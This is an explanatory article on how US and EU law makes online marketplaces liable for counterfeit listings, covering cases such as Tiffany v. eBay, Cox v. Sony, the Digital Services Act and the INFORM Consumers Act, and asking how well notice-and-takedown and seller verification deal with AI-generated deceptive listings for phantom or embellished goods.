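# Marketplace liability for counterfeits and its extension to AI-generated deceptive listings

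## What an AI-generated deceptive listing is, and how it differs from a counterfeit

An AI-generated deceptive listing is an online offer of goods that misleads buyers about the goods or the seller, and in which generative AI produced some or all of the images, text, video or seller identity. Such listings appear in social media ads, in standalone web shops and on online marketplaces such as Amazon, Temu and Taobao, where independent sellers offer goods. A counterfeit is a product that bears a copy of a registered trademark without the owner's consent. Marketplaces have struggled with counterfeit sellers for two decades, and much of the law on marketplaces' liability for their sellers' conduct grew out of disputes over counterfeits. How well that law suits deceptive listings that copy no trademark is now an open question in the United States, the European Union and several Asian jurisdictions.

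In autumn 2026, video ads for heated, heavily decorated robes spread across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Some of the robes imitated the gowns of Disney characters, and the ads suggested that shops such as H&M had them in stock. Agence France-Presse (AFP) followed up several purchases in *Fake gifts, real losses as AI ads proliferate* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). H&M told AFP that customers had asked for the robes, but that it did not sell them and the ads used its name falsely. One shopper, Tia Evans, paid more than $200 for four robes after seeing the ad repeatedly. The shop's website went offline soon afterwards, and the vendor never answered her messages. Another shopper, the blogger Michelle Richard, was still waiting for a robe and got reliable tracking details only after reporting the purchase to a credit card company.

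### Four kinds of deceptive listing

Several different deceptions go under the same name, and they come to light at different moments.

An *embellished product* is a real item that the listing shows as better than it is. ChinaTechNews' *AI Product Images Trigger Consumer Backlash During China's Singles' Day Shopping Festival* (2026) reports that Zhou Ting, a Chinese student, waited a month for a dress and received a wrinkled garment with a different hemline. Sellers have long retouched photographs, but as Zhou pointed out, they used to start from a photograph of the actual product, whereas an AI model can generate details that no garment ever had. Sometimes the picture comes before the product. A Twin Cities PBS programme described how a seller generates an attractive product page, then hires a cheap manufacturer to make something that vaguely resembles the pictures, and pays a broker for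 good reviews.

A *phantom product* does not exist or never ships. Examples are Evans's robes and a $280 "smart" Christmas tree that another shopper described to AFP. The tree seller's website vanished after payment, leaving only a fake invoice. Phantom products can be hard to distinguish from embellished ones, because some sellers send a token item so that buyers cannot claim non-delivery. A workable test is whether the buyer receives a recognisable version of the pictured item.

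With an *invented seller*, the person or history behind the shop is false. Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026), in *Visual investigation*, a report for ABC News, identified dozens of online retailers that used AI images and videos to pose as struggling craftsmen or small family businesses. George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps all used much the same story of an owner retiring after decades in business. A lamp shop called Aluné claimed an address on one of New York's most expensive streets, but the reporters found no trace of it there. The goods may be real, but the buyer pays extra for the story or out of sympathy. On marketplaces, sellers often invent customers. Luo and Xu (2026), in *买家秀都AI生成了？*, a video report for the Beijing News, ran buyers' reviews and "real" photographs through the Chinese police's anti-fraud app, which classed them as AI-generated.

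The last type is the *AI-assisted counterfeit*, an ordinary fake with AI-written copy or AI-made pictures. A bag with a copied logo is a counterfeit whether its seller wrote the description, stole it or had a chatbot write it. AI makes the listing cheaper to produce, and perhaps harder to spot because the wording is less clumsy, but it doesn't change the trademark owner's claim.

One listing can fall into several of these categories. The robe ads, for example, offered a phantom product and used a real retailer's name to make it credible.

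### What each party can see and control

Six parties have some part in such a sale. They know very different things.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | The goods, or the fact that there are none; how it made the pictures | The listing, the goods, and the shop name, which it can drop for a new one |
| Marketplace | The account behind the listing, its sales, returns and complaints; seldom the goods themselves | Whether the listing appears and how high it ranks; often, when the seller gets the money |
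| Generator provider (a company that offers an AI model or tool that makes text, images or video) | The seller's request and the resulting output; not what the seller later ships | What the tool will make, and whether the output carries a watermark or similar mark of origin |
| Payment company | The merchant's account and the charges that customers dispute | Whether to reverse a charge, and whether the merchant can go on taking cards |
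| Trademark owner | Its own goods and marks, and so a copy of them | Complaints and lawsuits, but only where someone uses its mark |
| Buyer | The listing before paying; the parcel afterwards | Whether to buy, and then whether to return, dispute or complain |

Only the seller knows both what the picture shows and what will go into the parcel. A marketplace might suspect a problem after a run of returns, and a payment company after disputed charges, but by then some buyers have already paid. Some marketplaces also offer sellers AI tools that write listings, which makes them generator providers as well. Buyers who use AI shopping assistants may fare no better. These assistants have steered people towards shops that scammers built with AI, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026).

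Many of the best-documented cases involve no marketplace. Evans bought from a standalone website after seeing ads on social media, and most of the invented sellers in the ABC investigation also had their own sites. A marketplace liability law would not have covered these sales unless it also applied to the services that carried the ads. Whether a sale goes through a marketplace can also affect refunds. Maggie McGaugh, who makes videos that expose AI-advertised goods, told AFP that most of the test purchases go through Temu because it refunds customers for items that do not arrive.

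### The missing trademark owner

A counterfeit harms the trademark owner, who is well placed to object. The owner knows its own products, can often recognise a copy from the listing alone, and loses sales and reputation if it stays silent. It also has staff or lawyers who deal with counterfeits every week. Notice and takedown, the procedure in which someone reports a listing and the marketplace must remove it or risk liability, relies heavily on the owner. The marketplace does not have to judge every handbag itself because the owner is better informed and searches for copies at its own expense.

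Most phantom products, embellished products and invented sellers involve no such person. Nobody owns the look of a robe that an AI model made up. That leaves the buyer, who usually learns of the deception after paying and may not learn of it at all. Denny Svehla, a musician who bought a flat cap and added a tip to help a retiring craftsman, became suspicious only after seeing that the "handmade" cap was shipping from mainland China. If it had shipped from Ohio, Svehla might have blamed its poor quality on bad luck.

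Buyers also have little reason to pursue a complaint, because the sum is small, returning the item is a nuisance, and the next victim is a stranger. Zhou returned the dress and blocked the shop. Experts told Katersky and colleagues that by the time other buyers complain or leave bad reviews, the site has often gone offline or moved on to another product. Rahman and Sultana (2026) describe a similar pattern without AI in *Bonik Somiti*, a study of informal selling in Bangladesh, much of it through social media. They surveyed 124 people and interviewed 36, and found that buyers' warnings were scattered, hard to verify and seldom led to a resolution, while fraudsters simply changed identity. The finding applies only in part to large marketplaces with refund desks, which have stronger controls, but it shows what enforcement looks like when it depends on buyers alone.

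Counterfeiting and deceptive listing are also different legal wrongs. Trademark infringement depends on the use of someone's mark and can happen without fooling the customer. A person who pays $30 for a "Rolex" at a market stall generally knows what it is, and Rolex can still sue. Deception depends on what the seller led the buyer to believe and whether it mattered to the purchase, and it need not involve a trademark. Different people may also be able to sue. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the US Supreme Court explained that the Lanham Act, the federal statute on trademarks and false advertising, does not protect a consumer whom an advertiser has tricked into a disappointing purchase. Such a buyer has to rely on consumer protection law, contract, the card company or a public regulator. An honest competitor could in principle sue for false advertising under the Act, but a maker of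 real robes would first have to find the seller, who may have closed the shop by then.

Some of these listings do involve a brand owner who can object. H&M had good reason to object to the robe ads, though only to the use of its name and not to the robe. BrandShield, a company that sells protection against online impersonation, surveyed 1,029 US adults in 2026. PPC Land reported that most of the scams they described involved someone posing as a company they trusted, and that about three in ten respondents would stop clicking on the real brand's ads afterwards, even though almost none blamed the brand. BrandShield has a commercial interest in that result, but it is still a plausible reason to expect brands to police the use of their names, and to expect much less from anyone when a listing uses no brand's name.

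### How common such listings are

The fullest survey comes from China, where the newspaper China Youth Daily and the survey service wenjuan.com collected 1,334 valid questionnaires about AI product images around Singles' Day, the 11 November shopping festival. ChinaTechNews reported that 81.5% of respondents had noticed more AI-generated images in that year's sale, 33.9% called the increase significant, and 89.0% saw the images as an upgraded form of the misleading product photograph. Clothing, shoes and bags drew the most complaints, from 53.8% of respondents. *95.8%受访者感觉AI卖家秀让自己“没底”* (Du, 2026), published in China Youth Daily, reported that 51.4% said AI product images had misled them, and 9.0% said it had happened many times. Another 35.2% suspected they had been misled but could not tell whether the image was AI-made.

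That last group is the main reason for caution, since more than a third of the sample did not know whether they had experienced what the survey asked about. The sample also leans towards the people who complain most. About 91% were born since 1980 and 60% were women, who were more likely than men to call the images misleading (91.8% against 84.8%). The most common faults in Du's list were wrong colours (58.6%) and a false cut or false details (50.2%), which a buyer can discover only when a parcel has arrived. The survey therefore mostly concerns embellished products and provides little evidence about phantom ones, although 45.6% did mention AI-made reviews and customer photographs.

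The only US figure in the AFP report in Tuoi Tre News is that 43% of Americans said in an October 2026 survey that AI-generated ads had duped them. This is probably the same 43% that appears in Sostav's *43% американцев столкнулись с вводящей в заблуждение рекламой с ИИ* (2026), a Russian advertising trade press article on a survey by the company Auros. Sostav makes the milder claim that 43% believe advertising that uses AI has misled them, which need not mean that they bought anything. It doesn't give the number of respondents, but it reports that Auros also tested them. They recognised real products 52% of the time on average and fully generated ones 42% of the time. When a picture showed a real product that AI had altered, only 20% identified it correctly, and 60% thought the product was completely invented. People this unsure will sometimes blame AI for an ordinary bad purchase and sometimes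 fail to notice when AI did fool them.

In a 2025 survey by AARP, the American organisation for older people, 39% of adults had experienced fraud when buying through an online ad, with or without AI, according to the Massachusetts Healthy Aging Collaborative's *AARP Survey Studies Fraud Risk During the Holiday Season* (2025). Taken literally, this figure and the one from the Auros survey would mean that AI ads alone have now deceived more Americans than all online ads had a year before. It seems likelier that many people in the Auros survey were counting ads that annoyed or briefly fooled them. The security company Malwarebytes found a still higher share in its survey of 1,500 adults in the United States and four European countries, where half had met an AI-driven scam in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated*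 (2026). Its question covered scam messages and cloned voices as well as false listings.

These surveys all measure what shoppers noticed, suspected or remembered, not the number of fraudulent listings or the money lost to them. Two other sources count related things. Resemble AI, which sells tools for detecting synthetic media, examined Facebook and Instagram ads from 509 brands. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports its finding that one file in 11 contained AI media and that almost none of those disclosed it. This measures AI use rather than deception, since an AI-made ad can show an accurate product. *AI Ads Are Flooding Black Friday With Fake Gifts* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to the Better Business Bureau, a US complaints body, a rise in scam reports that mention AI from 1,855 in 2025 to 4,312 by late November 2026. That figure is second-hand,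 covers scams of every sort, and rises whenever victims become readier to suspect AI. The increase is probably real, but the size of the problem and its division among the four kinds remain unknown.

There are four competing views on what marketplaces should do about AI-generated deceptive listings. Under the first, a marketplace is responsible for a listing only after someone has reported it. Under the second, it would have to verify who its sellers are, before or while they trade. The third relies on marketplaces' own programmes, in which trademark owners register their brands and have fakes blocked or removed. The fourth and most demanding would require marketplaces to screen listings and compensate buyers who lose money. A further argument, compatible with any of these, is that generator providers share responsibility. The disagreement is about whether anyone can recognise a false listing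 before the sale, whether verification reduces fraud or only leads fraudsters to borrow identities, what a marketplace owes when its own AI wrote the listing, and who covers the buyer's loss when the seller has disappeared.

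## The case for liability only after notice

Liability only after notice is the closest of these views to the law marketplaces already face over counterfeits. Its defenders first point to the number of listings. When the jeweller Tiffany sued eBay, the site was receiving more than six million new listings a day and held about 100 million at any one time, according to Sack (2010), in *Tiffany Inc. v. eBay, Inc*, the leading American judgment on the subject. eBay never handled the goods, and even if it had, its staff would often have lacked the expertise to tell a real bracelet from a copy. On this view, the seller should be liable for a false listing from the start, and the marketplace only if it learns that a particular listing is unlawful and leaves it up.

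The rule is also meant to protect honest sellers. A marketplace that had to pay for every fake it missed would remove anything doubtful, including some genuine goods. Sack argued that if eBay had to guarantee every Tiffany item, people would find it harder to resell real second-hand jewellery. The trial judge had seen some basis for eBay's suspicion that Tiffany wanted to shut that resale market down. A simpler argument is that the person who lied should pay. The think tank AEI, in *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision*, praised a 2026 Supreme Court ruling on internet providers because it put liability on those most responsible for the harm.

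Defenders add that marketplaces have their own reason to remove fakes, because buyers who keep receiving them will leave. In the last six weeks of 2004, 125 buyers complained to eBay about "Tiffany" goods they believed were counterfeit. Sack accepted the argument, but conceded in a footnote that eBay also earned fees on undetected fakes.

### What counts as knowledge in US trademark law

The Lanham Act does not mention people who help an infringer. Judges filled the gap with contributory liability, which is liability for helping another person commit a wrong. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), Ives Laboratories complained that makers of a generic drug had led pharmacists to mislabel it as Ives's own. The Supreme Court said that a manufacturer or distributor is responsible for an infringement if it intentionally induces it, or if it keeps supplying its product to someone it knows, or has reason to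 know, is infringing.

In a commentary in the International Trademark Association's journal (2026), David Bernstein, Megan Bannigan and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton trace the test to two older cases. In a 1924 case, a drug company was liable because its salesman had encouraged druggists to fill prescriptions for Coco-Quinine with its rival product, Quin-Coco. In a 1946 case, Coca-Cola sued a smaller cola maker because bars served its drink to people who had ordered Coca-Cola, and the smaller company won. The judge held that a supplier need not cut off customers merely because some of them might cheat, and the notice rule rests on much the same idea.

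Inwood concerned goods, and courts later extended it to services. The Ninth Circuit's *15.22 Derivative Liability*, a model instruction for juries in the western states, requires the trademark owner to prove that the defendant supplied a service to a seller who used it to infringe. The defendant must have known or had reason to know of the infringement and kept supplying the service. It must also have had direct control over the means of infringement and monitored them, and the owner must have suffered damage. Most lawsuits against marketplaces depend on the meaning of "reason to know".

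To support its case against eBay, Tiffany bought "Tiffany" items on the site and found that 73.1% were counterfeit in 2004 and 75.5% in 2005. The trial judge thought the method was flawed, but agreed that a significant portion of the Tiffany silver jewellery on the site was fake and that eBay knew this in general terms. eBay also earned $4.1 million between April 2000 and June 2004 from completed jewellery and watch listings with "Tiffany" in the title, and it advertised the brand's goods.

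eBay's defence was its record. It spent up to $20 million a year on trust and safety, and more than 200 of its employees worked only on infringement. Software screened new listings, with about 90 keywords for Tiffany alone. Under its notice and takedown programme, VeRO, a trademark owner could report a listing, and eBay removed 70 to 80% of reported listings within twelve hours. It suspended hundreds of thousands of sellers a year, tens of thousands of them on suspicion of infringement. By late 2006 it was also holding back some new listings of Tiffany and other brands from buyers for six to twelve hours, so that the owners could look first.

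The appeal court ruled for eBay on trademark infringement. Sack wrote that to be liable, a service provider must have some knowledge of which particular listings infringe or will infringe. Tiffany's letters and test purchases had not identified sellers who were then offering fakes. The letters had asked eBay to presume that anyone selling five or more Tiffany items was a counterfeiter, but the trial judge found no basis for that presumption. eBay did remove the listings that Tiffany reported. Tiffany's supporters objected that brands would have to police the site day and night, and the judges replied that they could not rewrite the law to suit one side.

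They did set two limits. Under the doctrine of willful blindness, a marketplace that suspects infringement and deliberately avoids finding out which listings infringe is treated as knowing about them. A marketplace is also responsible for its own statements, so the judges sent Tiffany's complaint about eBay's advertisements back to the trial court, where Tiffany lost for lack of evidence that the ads had misled anyone.

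Thirteen years later, the Ninth Circuit took a similar position in *Y.Y.G.M. SA v. Redbubble, Inc* (Nelson, 2023). Redbubble is a marketplace where users upload designs and outside contractors print them on clothing and gifts and ship the goods. The judges held that willful blindness requires awareness of specific infringements or specific infringers, and they vacated parts of a verdict that the clothing brand Brandy Melville had won against Redbubble. The law professor Goldman, in *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Messy Law of Contributory Trademark Infringement Online*, pointed out that the judges did not say what a valid notice must contain, or whether a report about one design obliges the marketplace to find every copy of it. On remand in 2024, however, the trial judge held that the jury could still have found willful blindness, because Redbubble knew that many products probably infringed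 yet screened only a third of them.

One case shows how precise a notice must be. Microtech, a knife maker, wrote to the weapons marketplace GunBroker about replicas of its knives and listed seventeen registered trademarks. It gave no web addresses, item numbers or seller names, and supplied none when GunBroker's lawyers asked. GunBroker searched anyway and removed 21 listings. In *Microtech Knives, Inc. v. Outdoors Online, LLC and Jon Janecek* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ruled for the marketplace without a trial. According to a summary by the law firm Knobbe Martens, general evidence of widespread infringement did not amount to knowledge or reason to know.

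Courts have been stricter with the owners of physical premises. In *Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996), the Ninth Circuit let a claim proceed against a flea market whose vendors were openly selling fakes. In *Luxottica v. Airport Mini Mall* (2019), the eyewear company had told a mall's landlords only that unnamed tenants might be selling counterfeits. The appeal court upheld the verdict against the landlords because a jury could reasonably expect them to take a quick look around the mall's 130 booths. Some trial courts have applied the same reasoning online. Bernstein and colleagues describe a growing number of decisions in which general knowledge of counterfeiting and a failure to take reasonable steps may be enough for liability.

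Counterfeits are easier for a landlord to find than for an online marketplace, which explains much of the difference. A landlord can walk past 130 booths in an afternoon and see the fake logos. eBay had 100 million listings, and a careful counterfeiter may post a photograph of a genuine bracelet. If a listing has no logo, even an inspection like the landlord's would reveal very little.

### Whether knowledge is still enough after *Cox v. Sony*

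In March 2026 the Supreme Court rejected liability based on knowledge and inaction in copyright, a related field. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices in 2013 and 2014 about customers sharing music illegally. Cox had a thirteen-strike policy. According to the law professor Ochoa in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, it cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in those two years, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

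The justices unanimously ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, so knowing about an infringer and doing nothing is no longer enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement through specific acts, such as marketing its service as a tool for piracy, or that the service has no substantial lawful use.

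Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but would have kept aiding and abetting as a further ground of liability. They warned that the majority had made the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 obsolete, because a company that faces no liability does not need one. The safe harbour protects hosting services from liability for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material on notice. The majority replied that the safe harbour is only a defence and creates no duties.

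Reactions differ on whether the ruling was wise. *Getting Online Copyright Right*, a defence of the ruling in the George Washington Law Review, presents the new standard as relatively workable after years of confusion in the lower courts. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, expect in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) that copyright owners will find it harder to win against shopping sites and AI companies too.

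The justices did not mention Inwood, but Ochoa observes that the standard they rejected for copyright is nearly identical to the one the Court had set for trademarks. Bernstein and colleagues think that trademark law will probably have to follow. Judges created contributory liability in both fields from the same common law, so differences between the two statutes should not affect it. Policing users is also the same burden for an intermediary whether they infringe copyrights or trademarks. And in 1984, in a case about Sony's video recorders, the Supreme Court described the trademark test as the narrower of the two. If Inwood survives unchanged, the trademark test is now the broader one, and brand owners will be able to hold intermediaries liable where copyright owners no longer can.

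Judges could also use the 1984 opinion to narrow Inwood without overruling it, because that opinion restated the test without the words "reason to know". If they went further and required intent, the flea-market and landlord cases would no longer be good law. eBay would still win against Tiffany, but the reason would be that its site plainly has lawful uses. The $20 million a year it spends on safety would not matter. Even willful blindness might no longer be enough for liability, because a company can avoid learning about fakes without wanting anyone to sell them.

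However, Inwood remains a Supreme Court precedent, and lower courts cannot discard it. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, still on its website in July 2026, notes that contributory trademark infringement requires no finding of intent. Ochoa adds that a court could treat trademark law differently because of its purpose. Copyright and patent law, which the Court treats as related, reward creators, while trademark law also protects buyers from confusion.

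A marketplace also knows its users better than an internet provider does. Cox could see that someone on a household's connection had shared a file, but not who. A marketplace deals with a seller's own account, displays the listing and often takes a share of the price. Jeffrey Wakolbinger, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, thought courts might find shopping sites "much less of a sympathetic actor". This difference seems the better reason for caution about extending Cox. Judges who want to limit trademark liability can still base it on knowledge but require that the knowledge be specific, as in Tiffany.

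Promotion may be the next point of dispute. Before Cox, a New York judge allowed the owner of the "Baby Shark" brand to proceed against Alibaba, which had allegedly given sellers of fakes "Gold Supplier" status and bought the brand's name as an advertising keyword. The law firm White & Case's *The Cox effect* suggests that such facts might still support a finding of intent, and advises marketplaces to keep promotion automated and free of human choice. The advice is legally sound, but it rewards marketplaces for having nobody review what they promote.

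The first rulings settle little. In *Lee v. SBS* (July 2026), a copyright owner who represented himself sued eBay over karaoke machines that allegedly contained his songs. eBay had apparently removed the listings he reported, but he wanted it to keep the machines off the site permanently. A California judge dismissed the claim under Cox. Goldman writes in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim* that Lee would probably have lost under the old law too, but later and at greater cost to eBay. In *Pepaj v. Barcode*, decided the same month, a court in Washington dismissed a trademark claim against the landlord of an alleged infringer. The judge remarked that the plaintiffs had not come close to meeting the Cox standard, but did not decide whether it applied to trademarks.

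### The European exemption and its limits

European courts disagreed more at first. In the summer of 2008, a French court ordered eBay to pay the luxury group LVMH $63 million for failing to prevent sales of counterfeits, according to JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules Ebay has no duty to police trademarks* (2010). A Belgian court cleared eBay of a similar claim by the cosmetics brand Lancôme that summer.

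The EU's current rule is in the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024. A service that hosts users' content is not liable for illegal content it does not actually know about. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it learns of the content, it must act quickly to remove it or block access to keep the exemption. The Act forbids authorities to impose a general duty to monitor what users post, but it requires marketplaces to check who their traders are. A marketplace that loses the exemption is liable only if the claimant shows that it broke another rule.

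The Act defines notices much more precisely than American trademark law does. Anyone may send one, but the sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, such as a web address, and normally supply a name and email address. The notice gives the marketplace knowledge only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Illegal content includes anything that breaches EU or national law, so it covers a listing that misleads consumers even if it copies nobody's brand. A European buyer misled by a listing for a robe can therefore report it, whereas only rights owners could report listings through eBay's VeRO programme.

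In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice limited the exemption. It held that a marketplace loses protection if it plays an active role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the offers. Examples include helping sellers optimise how offers are presented and promoting those offers. Even a passive marketplace loses protection if it ignores facts that would have alerted a diligent business. The court added that national courts must be able to order measures to prevent the same seller from infringing the same trademark again.

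In *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022), the shoe designer argued that Amazon was itself using Louboutin's trademark when outside sellers advertised red-soled shoes on its site. The Court accepted that this was possible if shoppers would think Amazon was selling the shoes itself. It pointed out that Amazon presented all offers in the same way, put its logo on outside sellers' advertisements, and stored and delivered their goods. A marketplace in that position may be liable as a direct infringer even if no one has notified it of the infringement.

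The Digital Services Act applies a similar idea to consumer law. A marketplace cannot rely on the hosting exemption against consumer claims if the way it presents a listing would lead the average consumer to believe that the marketplace, or someone under its control, is the supplier. This could help the buyer of a phantom product. But a marketplace can largely avoid the exception by clearly naming the seller, even if that seller is invented.

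In December 2025 the Court went further in a data protection case. Someone had posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that Russmedia was itself responsible for the personal data in the advertisement and could not use the hosting exemption to escape data protection law. Before publishing an advertisement that contains sensitive data, such as details of someone's sex life or health, a marketplace must check that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. *Russmedia* will seldom affect a listing for a robe, which contains no such data. But prompt removal on notice was not enough in that case, and a rule of liability only after notice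 would require nothing more.

### Claims by deceived buyers under Section 230

American law protects marketplaces more when the complaint is deception than when it is counterfeiting. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. It has an exception for intellectual property claims, which is why the court in Tiffany could consider what eBay knew, but none for ordinary consumer protection claims.

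In *Gentry v. eBay* (2002), buyers of sports memorabilia with forged autographs sued eBay in California, partly under a state law on the sale of such items. The appeal court dismissed their claims because they would have made eBay liable for what its sellers had written. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeal court held that a service keeps its protection even after someone tells it that a post is false, because liability on notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about. A rival seller's false advertising claim would probably fail too, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that such a claim under the Lanham Act does not fall within the intellectual property exception unless it involves intellectual property.

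The protection covers other people's content, so a marketplace can still be liable for its own statements and promises. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit barred negligence claims by people who had lost money through fraudulent Facebook advertisements, but let them argue that Meta had broken a contractual promise to act against such advertisements. A marketplace buyer could try the same argument if the marketplace's terms contained a firm enough promise.

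Liability after notice would therefore be a new burden on American marketplaces when a deceptive listing copies no brand. Marketplaces can now generally ignore a buyer's report about a seller's false pictures without becoming liable to the buyer for them.

### A listing that copies no brand

Suppose a seller offers a heated velvet robe for $40. An AI model made every picture, the shop name is a week old, and the listing shows no brand. The seller has no such robe and sends each buyer a thin fleece blanket so that the tracking record shows a delivery.

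| Who might report it | When | What they could show |
|---|---|---|
| Trademark owner | Never, since the listing uses no mark | Nothing |
| Rival robe maker | As soon as the listing appears | That the pictures look generated, or the robe could not work |
| Consumer group or regulator | After a test purchase arrives | The picture beside the blanket |
| Buyer | After the parcel arrives | The picture beside the blanket |

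The rival's early report is the weakest evidence. AI-made pictures can be accurate, so a report that this one looks generated does not show that the listing is unlawful. Even under the Digital Services Act, a marketplace could reasonably say it still had no knowledge of anything illegal. The buyer's photograph is much better evidence, but it arrives late.

Invented but plausible figures show how much the delay matters. If ten people a day order the robe and delivery takes three weeks, the first buyer learns the truth on day 21. If that buyer complains at once and the marketplace removes the listing within 24 hours, the standard eBay met for Tiffany, about 220 people will have ordered, at a cost of $8,800. A trademark owner who spotted a copied logo on the first day would have stopped the sales at about 20 orders, or $800. Delivery can also take longer than three weeks, as Zhou Ting's Singles'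 Day dress took a month. Refunds would reduce the loss, as would holding payment until delivery, but those remedies do not depend on notice.

Removal then costs the seller very little. At the time of the Tiffany case, eBay charged between $0.20 and $4.80 to list an item, and it refunded its fees when it cancelled an auction after a trademark complaint. To relist, the robe seller needs a new title and new pictures, which an AI model can supply in minutes. If the marketplace has closed the account, the seller also needs another account, and its price depends on how carefully the marketplace checks identities.

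Counterfeiters relist too, but they are easier to find again. Buyers of a fake Tiffany bracelet search for the name or recognise the design, so the seller has to keep one or the other. eBay's keyword filters and Tiffany's own staff both relied on this. The robe seller can change the colour, the shop, the story and every photograph without losing anything. An order to keep the same listing down, which Lee wanted from eBay, would not catch the robe seller's next version.

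### Letting more people give notice

Defenders of the notice rule can reply that the lack of a trademark owner is no reason to abandon it, because lawmakers can let others send notices, as the Digital Services Act already does. American trademark law also offers some support, since the judges in Tiffany accepted that buyers' complaints, as well as the brand's reports, had given eBay reason to know about certain sellers.

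Buyers are the obvious candidates to give notice, since each one holds the evidence. A single complaint may only be about size or colour, but ten photographs of the same fleece blanket are hard to explain away. If a marketplace treated a cluster of "not as described" returns as notice, no buyer would need to write a legal argument. Consumer groups could make test purchases and spot that several shops send the same blanket, which individual buyers lack the patience to do. But Tiffany paid for its test purchases because it had sales to protect, and a consumer group would need another source of money.

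Under the Digital Services Act, national regulators can also certify expert bodies that are independent of online platforms as *trusted flaggers*, whose reports platforms must handle first. This can save time with counterfeits or illegal goods. It would save very little with the robe, because the delay comes from the parcel's journey, and faster handling of reports would shorten only the last of the 22 days.

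Attaching notice to the seller instead of the web address would change more. Proof that a seller misrepresented one blanket could then oblige the marketplace to review the account's other listings and warn buyers whose parcels are still on the way. *Redbubble* points in this direction by referring to specific infringers, which worried Goldman because it might amount to a one-strike rule. The Digital Services Act is more cautious, requiring platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after a warning. A seller who plans to disappear within a month may never reach that threshold.

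Wider notice also invites abuse. A rival could report an honest shop, and the marketplace would have no equivalent of the trademark register to consult, because no register records what a robe should look like. The Digital Services Act lets platforms stop processing reports from people who often send manifestly unfounded ones, but a seller could lose a week of Christmas sales before that happens.

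The proposal would therefore work much better against some deceptions than others. The most common complaints in the China Youth Daily survey, wrong colours and false cuts, usually involve a real garment from a seller who may want to stay in business. Such a listing can run for months, and a few good reports could end it or force the seller to replace the pictures. The proposal would do little against phantom products, whose sellers expect to be gone before the parcels arrive. In the United States, wider notice would also have no legal force against marketplaces until Congress amended Section 230. The SHOP SAFE bill would require marketplaces to screen for certain counterfeits, but it would not fill this gap because it also depends on a copied trademark.

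## The case for verifying sellers

When a marketplace closes a seller's shop, the seller can open another under a new name. Supporters of seller verification see this as the flaw in any rule that relies on removing listings. They want marketplaces to check each seller's identity, bank and tax details, a requirement lawyers often call the know-your-business-customer duty, after similar rules for banks. If every account is tied to a real person, a marketplace can block a banned seller from opening another shop. Buyers and regulators would know whom to sue, and a verified bank account would show where the money went.

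In the robe example, if each blanket cost $10 to buy and post, the seller kept about $6,600 of the $8,800 taken before removal. Where nobody checks identities, that seller can open another account in a few minutes with a new email address. To deter the seller, verification would have to make the new account cost more than $6,600 or prevent the seller from opening it. Verification doesn't require anyone to judge whether a picture is false, so the lack of a trademark owner matters much less than under a notice rule.

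Supporters of such a law in the United States had counterfeits in mind. *Cassidy, Durbin INFORM Consumers Act Goes Into Effect Today* (2023), an announcement from Bill Cassidy's office, argued that verification would help deter anonymous sellers of counterfeits. An article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' commentary, adds that many counterfeiters work anonymously from abroad, which makes them hard to identify and pursue. The same conditions make it hard to identify and pursue someone selling a robe that doesn't exist.

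### What the INFORM Consumers Act requires

Congress passed the INFORM Consumers Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 27 June 2023. INFORM is short for "Integrity, Notification, and Fairness in Online Retail Marketplaces". The Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers "high-volume third party sellers", meaning those that made at least 200 sales of new goods and took in at least $5,000 within twelve consecutive months of the past two years. Each marketplace counts only its own sales for which it or its payment processor handled the money. A seller with 190 sales on each of five marketplaces is therefore not covered.

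Within ten days of qualifying, the seller must give the marketplace a bank account number, a tax number, and a working email address and telephone number. A seller without a bank account can name a payee instead. A company must also supply a government identity document for someone who acts on its behalf, or an official record showing its name and address. In addition to the bank, tax and contact details, the Act requires an individual to give only a name, not an identity document.

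The marketplace then has ten days to verify the details. It may use any method that lets it reliably determine that the details are valid, belong to the seller and are neither stolen nor falsified. The Act presumes that information in a valid government-issued tax document is correct as of the document's date. At least once a year, the marketplace must ask the seller to certify that nothing has changed. If the seller doesn't respond, the marketplace must warn it and suspend its sales if it still hasn't responded ten days later.

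These time limits suit sellers who plan to stay in business. At ten orders a day, the robe seller passes $5,000 on day 13 and makes the 200th sale on day 20. The marketplace then has until day 30 to collect the seller's details, and a seller who ignores the request could keep trading until about day 40. But the first buyer's complaint ended the listing on day 22, eight days before the marketplace had to have even the seller's name.

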